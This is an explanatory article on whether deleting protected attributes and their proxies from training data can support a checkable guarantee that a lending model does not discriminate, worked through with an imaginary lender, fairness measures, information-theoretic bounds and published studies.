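# Can removing features guarantee that a trained model does not discriminate?

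## Feature removal and what it is meant to achieve

Feature removal is meant to stop a machine-learning model from discriminating. The developer deletes a characteristic such as race or sex from the data, deletes or alters any other features that seem to stand in for it, and retrains the model on the result. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) describe removing such stand-ins as a popular approach to fairness, and add that policymakers may expect developers to do it. It is harder to say whether feature removal can also support a guarantee that a regulator or a rejected applicant could check. That depends on what these steps do to the data and the model.

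### How a model learns from past cases

Models of this kind learn from examples. Each example pairs a person's features, which are facts on record at the time of the decision, with a label, which is the outcome the decision-maker wants to predict. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of parole, where the features might be a prisoner's age and education, and the label might be whether a court convicted that person again within five years.

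A training algorithm takes in many pairs of features and labels, looks for patterns that link the two, and produces a model, which is a function that takes a new person's features and returns a prediction. The features are usually written X, the true outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ. Training aims to choose a function for which Ŷ equals Y as often as possible, and this aim does not include fairness.

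Consider an imaginary lender with records of 10,000 past borrowers, 5,000 from group A and 5,000 from group B. Four of the records look like this:

| Group | Postcode area | Length of credit history | Income | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 14 years | £38,000 | Yes |
| B | South | 3 years | £41,000 | Yes |
| B | South | 6 years | £24,000 | No |
| A | South | 9 years | £29,000 | No |

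Repayment is the label, and every other column is a possible feature. The lender works in a town with two postcode areas, North and South. Of the group A borrowers, 4,000 live in North and 1,000 in South; of the group B borrowers, 1,000 live in North and 4,000 in South. Group B borrowers also tend to have shorter credit histories. The lender approves a new applicant's loan if the model predicts that the applicant will repay.

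A lender's model can discriminate even if nobody at the lender intends it to. If group B borrowers repaid less often in the old records, for whatever reason, a training algorithm that can use the group column will tend to mark down new applicants from group B. The history may itself be unjust. If employers have long refused certain jobs to pregnant women, a model trained on their decisions is likely to find a strong link between pregnancy and refusal and turn it into a general rule. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini give this example in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* and warn that such rules can lie unnoticed deep inside a model.

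### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that it is illegal or unfair to base a decision on. Which characteristics count depends on the law and the setting. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal consumer credit rules, restates the list for American lenders in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026): race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and an applicant's past use of consumer credit rights. For the imaginary lender, the protected attribute is group membership.

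A proxy is a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. First names, for example, often reveal gender. In the lender's data, postcode is a proxy for group. Someone who guessed "group A" for every borrower in North and "group B" for every borrower in South would be right about 8,000 of the 10,000. Several features can also form a joint proxy, which reveals the attribute even though each feature alone may reveal little or nothing. Ceccon and colleagues give a person's browsing history as an example.

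The word "proxy" has two senses, and the difference matters to anyone trying to remove a proxy. Tschantz points out that "zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association in the population, whereas "the credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what a particular model does. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with invented banks in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*. One bank decides on race itself. Another has no race column but accepts applicants from mostly white zip codes and rejects those from mostly Black ones, which has much the same effect. A third also decides by zip code, but the zip codes it chooses are, as a group, not associated with race. It could have inferred race from its data but did not. A table of correlations would look the same for both banks that use zip codes, because it describes the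 applicants and not the model.

### Two legal ideas

Two concepts from US discrimination law recur in almost every discussion of fair models. One is disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on the protected attribute or, on some readings, on a proxy for it. For example, a lender commits disparate treatment if it requires a higher income from group B than from group A. The concept is close to what European law calls direct discrimination.

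Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. It closely resembles indirect discrimination in European law. A lender that refuses everyone in South, where four-fifths of group B live, may be liable for disparate impact even if nobody at the lender was thinking about group B.

The second concept's place in American credit law is currently in dispute. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026), and two organisations challenged it in federal court in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home financing.

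### The removal procedure

Organisations differ in the details, but the procedure has a standard shape. Here it is with the lender's choices filled in.

1. **Choose the protected attribute.** The lender picks group membership.
2. **Delete it.** The group column disappears from the training data, and the model no longer has an input for it.
3. **List the features correlated with it.** The lender compares each remaining column with group membership. Postcode comes out on top, with length of credit history some way behind.
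4. **Delete or alter them.** The lender drops postcode. Credit history helps too much in predicting repayment for the lender to give it up, so it replaces the exact number of years with two broad bands, under five years and five or more.
5. **Retrain.** The training algorithm runs again on income and the banded credit history, and produces a new model.
6. **Declare the result clean.** The lender tells its board, its regulator and its customers that the model does not discriminate, because it has no access to group membership or to any known proxy.

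An organisation that only deletes the protected attribute and retrains the model is practising fairness through unawareness, the policy of withholding that attribute from the model. Searching for features correlated with the attribute is an attempt to fix this policy's best-known weakness.

To identify proxies, the columns that correlate with group membership, the lender has to know which group each borrower belongs to, so it must keep for analysis the information it withholds from the model. But Ruggieri and colleagues observe that a person's race is typically missing from decision records, and that in some settings nobody may collect it. A developer without this information has to identify proxies from outside sources, such as census figures, or from common sense.

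### Where the idea and its main objection came from

Researchers objected to feature removal before the procedure had a settled name. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied decision rules that software extracts from databases, such as rules for approving credit. They framed the problem as guaranteeing non-discrimination and found that this was not simple, because removing all the discriminatory attributes was not enough when other background knowledge was available.

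Two years later, a longer paper by the same researchers, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, gave an example. Suppose a lender's records include neighbourhood but not race. They assign 25% of New Yorkers to the bad credit class, but 95% of people in one neighbourhood. Census data show that 80% of the people in that neighbourhood are Black. Out of every 100 residents, then, 80 are Black and only five are outside the bad class. Even if all five are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents, or about 94%, are in the bad class. So we can calculate, without knowing any individual's race, that Black residents of this neighbourhood are at least 3.7 times as likely as New Yorkers in general to be in the bad class.

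The calculation shows why deleting a feature is not enough. Neighbourhood and race are linked in the city itself, so a lender cannot remove the link by editing its own files. The practice in the example has long been called redlining, which means denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the general problem its lasting name, redundant encoding. The paper lists discrimination based on redundant encoding among discriminatory practices, and describes it as replacing an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. It presents this as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the idea of ignoring attributes such as sex or race. The term now also covers the underlying condition, in which the remaining features contain information about the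 protected attribute, as the lender's postcode column does.

Dwork and colleagues give an example with richer data. They argue that deleting the fields in which Facebook users state their sex and whom they are interested in would almost certainly not conceal who is gay, and they cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends. Friends lists were not designed to record sexual orientation. Dwork and colleagues stress that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if no one has recognised them. This is a serious difficulty for feature removal, because its third step is to list the features to remove, and people cannot list encodings they have not recognised.

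The phrase "fairness through unawareness" was in use by 2016, when Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called the idea ineffective because of redundant encodings. Kusner and colleagues formally defined it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017): an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes in reaching decisions. Any function of the features X qualifies, provided that X leaves the attribute out, so a lender that accepts North and rejects South counts as fair.

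### Why organisations use it anyway

Removing features is popular, even though the objection to it is as old as the research field, partly because it is easy to do. Deleting a column and retraining the model takes little work and does not require anyone to choose among competing measures of fairness. The result is also easy to explain. A branch manager can tell a rejected applicant that the computer never had access to their race, which sounds like a sufficient explanation.

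Removing features also seems to fit the law, since a rule against deciding on the basis of race seems to call for a model that doesn't use race. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that unawareness is often said to avoid disparate treatment for this reason. This fit has probably mattered more to American lenders since July 2026. If the CFPB's reading of the credit statute survives in court, lenders outside the housing market will have less reason under that statute to worry about a model's effects and more reason to focus on its inputs.

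A better argument for the procedure is that part of it can be checked. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls unawareness "extremely simple to guarantee". Tschantz similarly argues that an inspector can find out whether the sensitive attribute is among the features by examining what data the developer collects and uses. Few other claims about a trained model are as easy to settle. However, the 2019 paper also states that withholding the attribute prevents the model from learning a direct bias, but it can still learn an indirect one through the other features.

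### What a sceptical outsider would want to know

A guarantee has to satisfy people who do not trust the developer's work, even if the developer might be content with a careful attempt. Dwork and colleagues' framework therefore assumes no trust in the company that wants to classify people. Their example is a credit card company that chose which cards to show visitors to its website, relying on an advertising network that had sorted those visitors into 66 groups. In their scheme, a trusted holder of the data would sort the visitors under a public standard of which people count as similar, and the card company could only state its preferences.

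Feature removal has no such division of labour. The same lender chooses the protected attribute, lists the proxies, decides how strong a correlation must be before it matters, retrains the model and declares that it does not discriminate. A regulator can check for herself that the group and postcode columns are gone, and can perhaps repeat the lender's correlations if the lender kept the data. But the lender's claim is about how the model treats people in group B, and nobody has yet examined a single loan decision. What the steps prove beyond the absence of certain columns depends first on what "does not discriminate" commits the lender to.

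## What a guarantee of non-discrimination has to state

The lender's declaration that its model does not discriminate is too vague for a regulator to test. She could compare approval rates, error rates, or decisions on pairs of applicants who differ only in group, and these tests may give conflicting results. She also does not know how large a difference the lender would count as discrimination, which applicants the declaration covers, or whether it applies to next month's retrained model. The lender has to specify six details before any finding could prove the declaration false.

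| Detail | What the lender must settle | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What counts as discrimination | The difference between the groups' approval rates |
| Tolerated amount, ε | How large a value is acceptable | 0.05, or five percentage points |
| Population, P | Whose applications the promise covers | Everyone who applies for a personal loan in 2027 |
| Set of models, H | Which models the promise covers | Every model that anyone trains on the cleaned data |
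| Confidence, 1 − δ | How often the check may give a wrong assurance | 95%, so δ is 0.05 |
| Evidence | What an outsider may inspect | A random sample of decisions, with each applicant's group |

Together, these details give the guarantee a general form:

> With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the set H has a gap of at most ε on the population P.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims for a guarantee of this form when one organisation transforms data and others use it for their own predictions. The user picks ε and δ, and the method returns either a transformation that has passed its test or the message "No Solution Found", which is appropriate when the sample is too small to support a strict guarantee. The formula does not include the evidence, but the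 evidence determines whether anyone except the lender can verify the rest of the guarantee.

### Measures of discrimination

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Suppose the lender had kept postcode, and its model approved everyone in North and refused everyone in South. It would approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 0.6. The gap does not depend on whether applicants repay.

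Equalised odds does take repayment into account. It requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. For the lender, a false positive is an approved applicant who then defaults, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. So the lender must refuse the same share of each group among people who would repay, and approve the same share of each group among people who would default. A model can miss this target by a little or a lot, so here too a guarantee needs a number for the size of the miss. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) average the difference between the groups' false positive rates and the difference between their false negative rates.

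A model is invariant to changing the protected attribute if its decision on each applicant stays the same when only the recorded group is changed, for example from B to A. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) write this as f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂), for any values x of the other features and any two values s₁ and s₂ of the protected attribute.

This is a demanding test for a model that takes the attribute as an input. Zhang and Sun trained a network in the ordinary way on law school records and found that changing the recorded gender altered the prediction for 74% of the people in the test data. They also report that when other researchers ran a checking program on 25 commonly used classifiers, it found violations of invariance in 19 and was inconclusive for the other six.

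Deleting the group column also passes this test. If the model has no input for group, changing the recorded group does not change anything the model receives, so the decision stays the same. This is true whatever the remaining features are. The rule that approves North and refuses South is invariant, for example, but its parity gap is 0.6. A lender that deletes the group column and then proves invariance has proved only that it deleted the column, and has not shown whether other features act as proxies for group.

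*Counterfactual Fairness* defines a stronger version of the idea, which requires that the decision would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to the other group and everything that depends on group had changed as well. In one of its examples, an insurer sets prices by car colour because aggressive drivers prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. Changing the race on the form does not change the price. But if the same driver had been of another race, the car might have been another colour and the price lower. Checking this property requires a model of what causes what, which an inspector cannot work out from a list of columns.

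### Why the measures conflict

Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly the people who would repay, so its parity gap is 0.2. It satisfies equalised odds because it makes no errors in either group.

The lender could close the gap by approving 2,500 people from each group. Doing this with the fewest errors means refusing 500 people in group A who would have repaid and approving 500 in group B who will default.

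| | Perfect model | Equal-approval model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A / group B | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.2 | 0 |
| False negative rate, A / B | 0 / 0 | 17% / 0 |
| False positive rate, A / B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 17% |
| Approved borrowers who repay, A / B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 80% |

The equal-approval model has an error rate of 10% in each group. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a model has a parity gap of zero, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their repayment rates. That difference is 20 percentage points here, so no model with a parity gap of zero can have a lower sum of error rates than this one. The bound holds because a group's approval rate can differ from its repayment rate by no more than the model's error rate in that group. With repayment rates of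 60% and 40%, equal approval rates must differ from the repayment rates by at least 20 percentage points in total.

The last row of the table shows predictive parity, which requires that approved applicants from each group repay at the same rate. According to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), no two of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity can hold together except in degenerate cases, such as a perfect model, which real lenders do not have. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) concludes that counterfactual fairness, a causal measure, does not imply demographic parity or follow from it, even approximately.

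So the lender has to choose, and there are respectable arguments on both sides. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out a model that predicts perfectly, which they say can hardly count as discriminatory. They add that parity does not ensure fairness, since a lender could approve good risks in one group and bad risks in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen by accident if the lender has little data on one group.

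The case for parity rests on doubts about the labels, because equalised odds treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Suppose the lender's staff used to forgive late payments by group A borrowers but recorded the same lateness as default for group B. The records would then have label bias, a systematic error against one group in the outcomes a model is trained to predict. A model that reproduced these records perfectly would still satisfy equalised odds. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) notes that when historical decisions are biased, measures that do not depend on them may be more suitable. Parity is one such measure. Removing features does not determine which criterion applies, so the lender has to choose, and a guarantee that does not state the choice could mean any of them.

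### Amount, population and confidence

A guarantee that tolerates only a small parity gap can still permit a large disparity. If a lender approves 4% of group A and 1% of group B for a premium card, the parity gap is only 0.03, but a group A applicant is four times as likely to get the card. McNamara and colleagues show more generally that a low limit on the difference between two approval rates does not by itself give a useful limit on their ratio. If the ratio is what matters, as it is under some legal standards, the guarantee has to limit the ratio.

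The population matters because a gap depends on both the model and the people it is applied to. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that researchers typically define group measures on a whole population rather than on a fixed set of test cases. If the same postcode rule is applied in a second town, where half of each group lives in North and half in South, its parity gap falls from 0.6 to 0. A move to another town could just as easily widen the gap. Lechner and colleagues observe that loan applicants differ between lenders, branches, sums requested and dates, and they prove that no useful way of cleaning data can guarantee parity on every possible population. A lender that promises fairness "for all applicants" therefore promises too much unless it says where and when the promise applies.

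A guarantee has to state a confidence level because nobody sees the whole population. Suppose a regulator draws 500 applicants at random from each group, finds approval rates near one half, and measures a gap of 0.03. By the usual normal approximation, she can be 95% confident only that the true gap is below about 0.08, which is not enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05. With 5,000 applicants from each group and the same measured gap, her upper limit would be just under 0.05.

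The 95% describes the checking procedure, not the share of applicants the lender treats fairly. If she repeated the check on many fresh samples, at least about 95 in every 100 would give an upper limit at or above the true value. The sample must also contain only applicants who were not in the model's training data. Luo and colleagues warn that some earlier methods estimated their limits from the training data, where a model fitted too closely to the examples can look fairer than it is.

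### What an outsider can inspect

Most outsiders see very little of a model. In a black-box audit, the auditor can send inputs and read the answers but cannot see the model's internal workings or training data. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), which studies such audits for language models used as classifiers, notes that auditors cannot independently verify a company's reports about itself, which may not match how the system behaves. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), the auditor has only a pool of cases that the model has already decided.

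A regulator can estimate a parity gap from a pool of decisions if it records each applicant's group, so the regulator needs the group column as much as a lender looking for proxies does. Equalised odds also requires the true outcomes. Hardt and colleagues count it as an advantage of their measure that an auditor needs only the decision, the group and the outcome, and doesn't have to interpret the features. In lending, however, nobody can observe whether the applicants who were refused would have repaid, so estimating the false negative rate requires an assumption or another source of data.

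An auditor cannot settle every question about discrimination by collecting more decisions. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a lower share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. This clears the university only if choice of department is an acceptable explanation, which is a judgement about society. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after that judgement is made, statistics on the group, features, outcomes and predictions cannot in general show whether the attribute also influences the decision by some other route. A guarantee that it does not must therefore rest on further evidence or assumptions about what causes the decisions.

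### Three kinds of user

The set of models, H, matters most when one organisation cleans the data and another uses it. McNamara and colleagues describe a credit bureau that cleans the data, a bank that trains a model on the result, and a government authority that oversees both. The bureau cannot control what the bank does with the data. Even within a single company, the team that removes the features may not be the one that trains next year's model.

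Lechner and colleagues distinguish three users of cleaned data by what they want.

- **A malicious user** wants to discriminate, and will pick whichever model does it best. To guard against this user, every possible model on the cleaned data must be fair.
- **An accuracy-driven user** wants correct predictions and does not care about fairness either way. Here it is enough that the most accurate models on the cleaned data are fair.
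- **A fairness-driven user** is looking for a model that is both fair and reasonably accurate. The cleaned data only has to make one such model possible.

A guarantee against the malicious user is the strongest, because it covers the other two. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* that when a company sells data, a buyer who is indifferent to fairness will not produce a larger gap than one who tries to maximize it. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) considers a regulator who releases cleaned data and has to make sure that every classifier on that data is fair, since the user may be actively trying to be unfair.

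Removing a feature also affects these users differently. Lechner and colleagues prove that deleting a feature can never help a malicious user, because it leaves that user with fewer options. A fairness-driven user also can only lose options. For an accuracy-driven user, the deletion can reduce or increase unfairness depending on the other features, even if the deleted feature has no correlation with group membership. Most lenders are presumably accuracy-driven, and the effect of a deletion is hardest to predict for this type of user.

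Training one model on the cleaned data and measuring the gap supports a claim about that model only. A guarantee about every model requires a different kind of argument. McNamara and colleagues also warn that a user who cares only about accuracy may have an incentive to run the single-model test with a weak learning algorithm, which detects little trace of group membership and makes the data look clean.

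### From guessing the group to limiting the gap

The largest parity gap that any model trained on the cleaned data could have depends only on how well someone could guess an applicant's group from that data, so finding it doesn't require training every possible model.

Call an applicant's cleaned record z. A model that sees only z amounts to a list of the records it approves. Its approval rate for each group is the share of that group whose records are on the list, and its parity gap is the difference between the rates for groups A and B. The largest gap the malicious user can achieve is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of z, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. This distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Adding randomness to the decisions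 does not help the malicious user, because the gap then becomes an average of gaps that are no larger than this maximum.

Now turn the lending model into a guessing game. Guess "group A" for everyone on the approval list and "group B" for everyone else. If the model approves a share a of group A and a smaller share b of group B, the guesses are right for a share a of group A and a share 1 − b of group B. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on each group, with 0.5 being chance. Here it is (a + 1 − b)/2, which rearranges to

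> a − b = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

The left side is the parity gap. If the model favours group B instead, swap the two guesses and the same calculation goes through. Every lending model corresponds to a way of guessing the group, and every way of guessing corresponds to a lending model, so the best guesser gives the largest gap:

> largest parity gap = total variation distance = 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1.

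McNamara and colleagues proved that this limit is tight, meaning some model reaches it. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) also links the lowest error in guessing the group to the total variation distance.

For a worked case, suppose the lender simplifies its cleaned data until each applicant falls into one of three cells.

| Cell | Share of group A | Share of group B | Difference |
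|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Credit history of five years or more | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 2. Shorter history, income of £30,000 or more | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3. Shorter history, lower income | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. The guessing game gives the same answer. The best strategy is to guess "group A" in cell 1 and "group B" in cell 3, and either guess works equally well in cell 2. If one guesses "group B" in cell 2, the strategy is right for 50% of group A and 60% of group B. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.55, and 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. No model that sees only these cells can have a parity gap above 0.1 on this population, regardless of the algorithm that trained it or its owner's intentions. With postcode alone, one could guess the group with a balanced accuracy of 0.8, so the same formula gives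 a limit of 0.6.

With three cells, there are eight ways to choose which cells to approve. Four of them have a gap of 0.1 and the other four have none. If repayment becomes less likely from cell 1 to cell 3, a lender who cares only about accuracy might approve cell 1, or cells 1 and 2. Either choice gives a gap of 0.1, the largest that even a malicious lender could produce. A lender who wants no gap would have to approve everybody, nobody, cell 2 alone, or cells 1 and 3 without cell 2, and none of these makes much sense as a lending policy.

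Madras and colleagues extend the same reasoning to equalised odds by applying it separately to people with each true outcome. The lender would compare the cells once among repayers and once among defaulters, which requires knowing who repaid. A credit bureau cleaning data for a bank may not know this, but it can compute the parity limit from z and group membership alone.

The limit of 0.1 also lowers the accuracy a model can achieve. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, the repayment rates differ by 0.2, but the approval rates may differ by at most 0.1. By Zhao and Gordon's argument, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the remaining 0.1 for any model trained on these cells.

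The example takes the shares in each cell as known exactly, but a real lender would have to estimate them from a sample. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) use "certificate" to mean a computed upper limit that allows for this uncertainty. They also note that the best guesser is hard to find when records are more complicated than a handful of cells.

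## Deleting the protected attribute and retraining

The lender begins by deleting the group column and retraining the model on the remaining features, which at this stage still include postcode. Retraining recalculates every weight, so the remaining features can partly replace the deleted column.

### Where the deleted column's weight goes

Suppose the lender predicts repayment from group and postcode alone, and its old records show these repayment rates.

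| Borrowers | Number | Repaid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, North | 4,000 | 2,480 | 62% |
| Group A, South | 1,000 | 520 | 52% |
| Group B, North | 1,000 | 480 | 48% |
| Group B, South | 4,000 | 1,520 | 38% |

A linear regression predicts an outcome by adding up a fixed amount for each feature. Fitted to these records, it gives

> predicted repayment rate = 0.62 − 0.14 × (group B) − 0.10 × (South),

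where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Living in South lowers the prediction by 10 percentage points, and belonging to group B lowers it by 14.

Without the group column, the algorithm can see only that 2,960 of the 5,000 borrowers in North repaid, and 2,040 of the 5,000 in South. The retrained regression is

> predicted repayment rate = 0.592 − 0.184 × (South).

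The weight on South has almost doubled, although nothing about South has changed. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. If a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, any remaining variable that correlates with it absorbs part of its effect. Here the new weight is the old one plus the deleted weight times the difference in group B's share of borrowers between South (80%) and North (20%):

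> −0.10 + (−0.14) × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.184.

If both areas had the same mix of groups, the weight on South would have stayed at −0.10. If postcode had matched group exactly, the weight on South would have changed by the full 14 points.

Suppose the lender approves anyone with a predicted rate of at least 0.5. With the group column, it approves all of group A and refuses all of group B, so its demographic parity gap is 1. Its predictions are right for 60% of borrowers. After the deletion, it approves North and refuses South. The gap falls considerably, to 0.6, but is still large. Accuracy falls only slightly, to 59.2%.

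### Training with the attribute, then masking it

One remedy is to remove the attribute after training instead of before. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019) propose this method, "train then mask", in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*. The developer trains the model on all the features, including the protected attribute, so that each feature gets its own weight. When the model is in use, the developer enters the same value of the attribute for everybody. Finally, the developer adds a constant to all the scores, chosen to maximize the accuracy of the decisions on a separate set of records.

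If the lender treats every applicant as a member of group A, its regression becomes 0.62 − 0.10 × (South), plus the constant. The smaller weight on South matters once the model includes another feature. Suppose the lender adds income, which in this example is unrelated to group or postcode, and every extra £1,000 raises the prediction by 0.01. To get the same score as an applicant in North, an applicant in South needs £18,400 more income after plain deletion, but only £10,000 more with masking.

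The method ensures that applicants who differ only in group get the same decision, as plain deletion does. The masked model also never reverses the most accurate full-information model's ranking of two members of the same group. Ghili and colleagues treat such reversals as a symptom of proxy use. In the lender's case, plain deletion would rank a group B applicant in South below another group B applicant in North who earns £15,000 less, while the full model would rank the South applicant higher.

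The second assurance depends on a condition called separability. All the features other than the attribute must combine into a single score, in the same way for both groups, and a higher score must always help. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition. A model may fail it if a long credit history counts for more in group A than in group B. Masking everyone as group A would then apply group A's weighting to group B.

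Neither assurance limits the parity gap. If postcode is the lender's only other feature, the most accurate constant still leads it to approve North and refuse South, and the gap stays at 0.6. On three real data sets, Ghili and colleagues measured these gaps with a linear classifier:

| Data set | All features used | Attribute deleted | Attribute masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | 0.170 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
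| German credit | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Masking lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with using all the features. On the income data, masking nearly halved the gap, while deletion barely changed it. On the reoffending data, deletion did almost as well as masking. The researchers also tried neural networks, which are not separable. On the German credit data, the masked network still reversed the order of about 26% of same-group pairs, compared with 33% after deletion.

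Masking can also help when the parity gap is misleading. Ghili and colleagues describe a hypothetical college that admits three-quarters of the protected group and half of everyone else, because the protected group has much better test scores. Yet the college rejects one applicant from the protected group and admits an otherwise identical applicant from outside it. Equalising the admission rates would make this discrimination worse, whereas masking removes the penalty on the protected group.

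Masking is harder for an outside inspector to verify than deletion, however. The training data contain the group column, so the inspector has to confirm that the running model receives the same value for every applicant, instead of just checking that the column is absent from the data.

### How much the other features reveal

The weight can move to other features only if they carry information about the attribute. There is a standard argument that they usually carry a lot. If many features each add a little independent information about race, a model with enough of them can predict race almost perfectly.

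Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested this on the health records of more than 7.7 million American patients. They kept the roughly 5.2 million who had reported their race or ethnicity and met the study's other criteria. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict race or ethnicity on four-fifths of these patients and tested it on the rest. The first version used only figures derived from names and home addresses, such as how common a surname is in each group. Later versions added more of each patient's record.

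| Features used | Number of features | Correct, all patients | Correct, average of six groups | Correct, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses | 21 | 88.1% | 50.4% | 40.1% |
| + age, sex, marital status, state | 83 | 88.6% | 50.9% | 42.5% |
| + language, tobacco use | 95 | 88.7% | 51.0% | 42.7% |
| + insurance, number of visits | 127 | 88.9% | 51.4% | 43.4% |
| + allergies, vital signs | 175 | 89.1% | 51.7% | 43.6% |
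| + diagnoses, procedures | 1,232 | 89.2% | 52.0% | 44.2% |

Guessing "White" for everyone would be right for about 75% of these patients, but its accuracy averaged across the six groups would be only 17%. The model did much better, but nearly all of its success came from the first 21 features. The other 1,211 added about one percentage point overall, even though the researchers had picked diagnoses partly for their association with race. They conclude that these features largely repeat one another, and that redundancy depends less on the amount of data than on a few informative inputs. All the other features combined never predicted race as well as names and addresses alone.

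These percentages understate what a malicious user could do with the full set. Only 9% of the patients are Black, so a model trained to maximize accuracy will predict "Black" only when it assigns that label a fairly high probability. A measure called AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for being Black than a randomly chosen patient from another group, and chance would give 0.5. AUC rose from 0.917 with names and addresses to 0.931 with the full set.

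An AUC this high means that some cut-off on the score must produce a large parity gap. If no cut-off produces a gap larger than J, the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so an AUC of 0.931 requires J to be at least 0.62. Someone with all 1,232 features could therefore build a decision rule that selects Black patients and other patients at rates at least 62 percentage points apart.

The study's reassuring result therefore applies mainly to models that don't use names or addresses, and to one kind of record. Cheng and colleagues say they cannot rule out stronger redundancy in other data. They also cite Talia Gillis's study of Boston mortgage applications, in which the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than zip codes did. A lender cannot assume its data resemble the health records.

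### The case for deletion

The lender's regression lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy while its parity gap fell from 1 to 0.6. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue that this pattern is common. Model multiplicity means many models can be about equally accurate on the same data but make different decisions. A developer can then choose one with a smaller parity gap, and deleting the attribute is one way to find it.

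Multiplicity arises mostly from borderline cases. Changing the decision on someone with a 52% chance of repaying lowers the expected accuracy for that person only from 52% to 48%. When the lender deleted the group column, the decision changed for 1,000 group A borrowers in South, who repaid at a rate of 52%, and 1,000 group B borrowers in North, who repaid at 48%. The model made 40 fewer correct predictions in each of these two groups, or 80 fewer out of 10,000 in total. If few people are near the cut-off, there is less room to change decisions with so little loss of accuracy.

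Höltgen and Oliver also explain why including the attribute can make the gap between groups larger than it is in the data. Logistic regression, which many organisations use to predict yes-or-no outcomes, adds a fixed amount for group membership and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. An amount that moves one person from 90% to 95% moves another from 50% to 68%. So a difference that is modest among safe applicants is large near the cut-off, where it changes decisions.

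They show the effect with census records from New York, using either education alone or education and sex to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. With sex included, the model predicted a high income for 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. In effect, women needed a master's degree to get that prediction, while men needed only an associate's degree, usually a two-year qualification. With sex removed, the figures were 38.9% for men and 44.9% for women. The gap shrank from 26.5 percentage points to six, now in women's favour, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

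In their main experiments, Höltgen and Oliver trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees with and without the protected attribute, which was sex or gender, race, or citizenship. They used two large American census data sets and records of 69,372 unemployed people in Switzerland. Deleting the attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes raised it. The parity gap shrank by 15% to 80%, and by around 20% for race.

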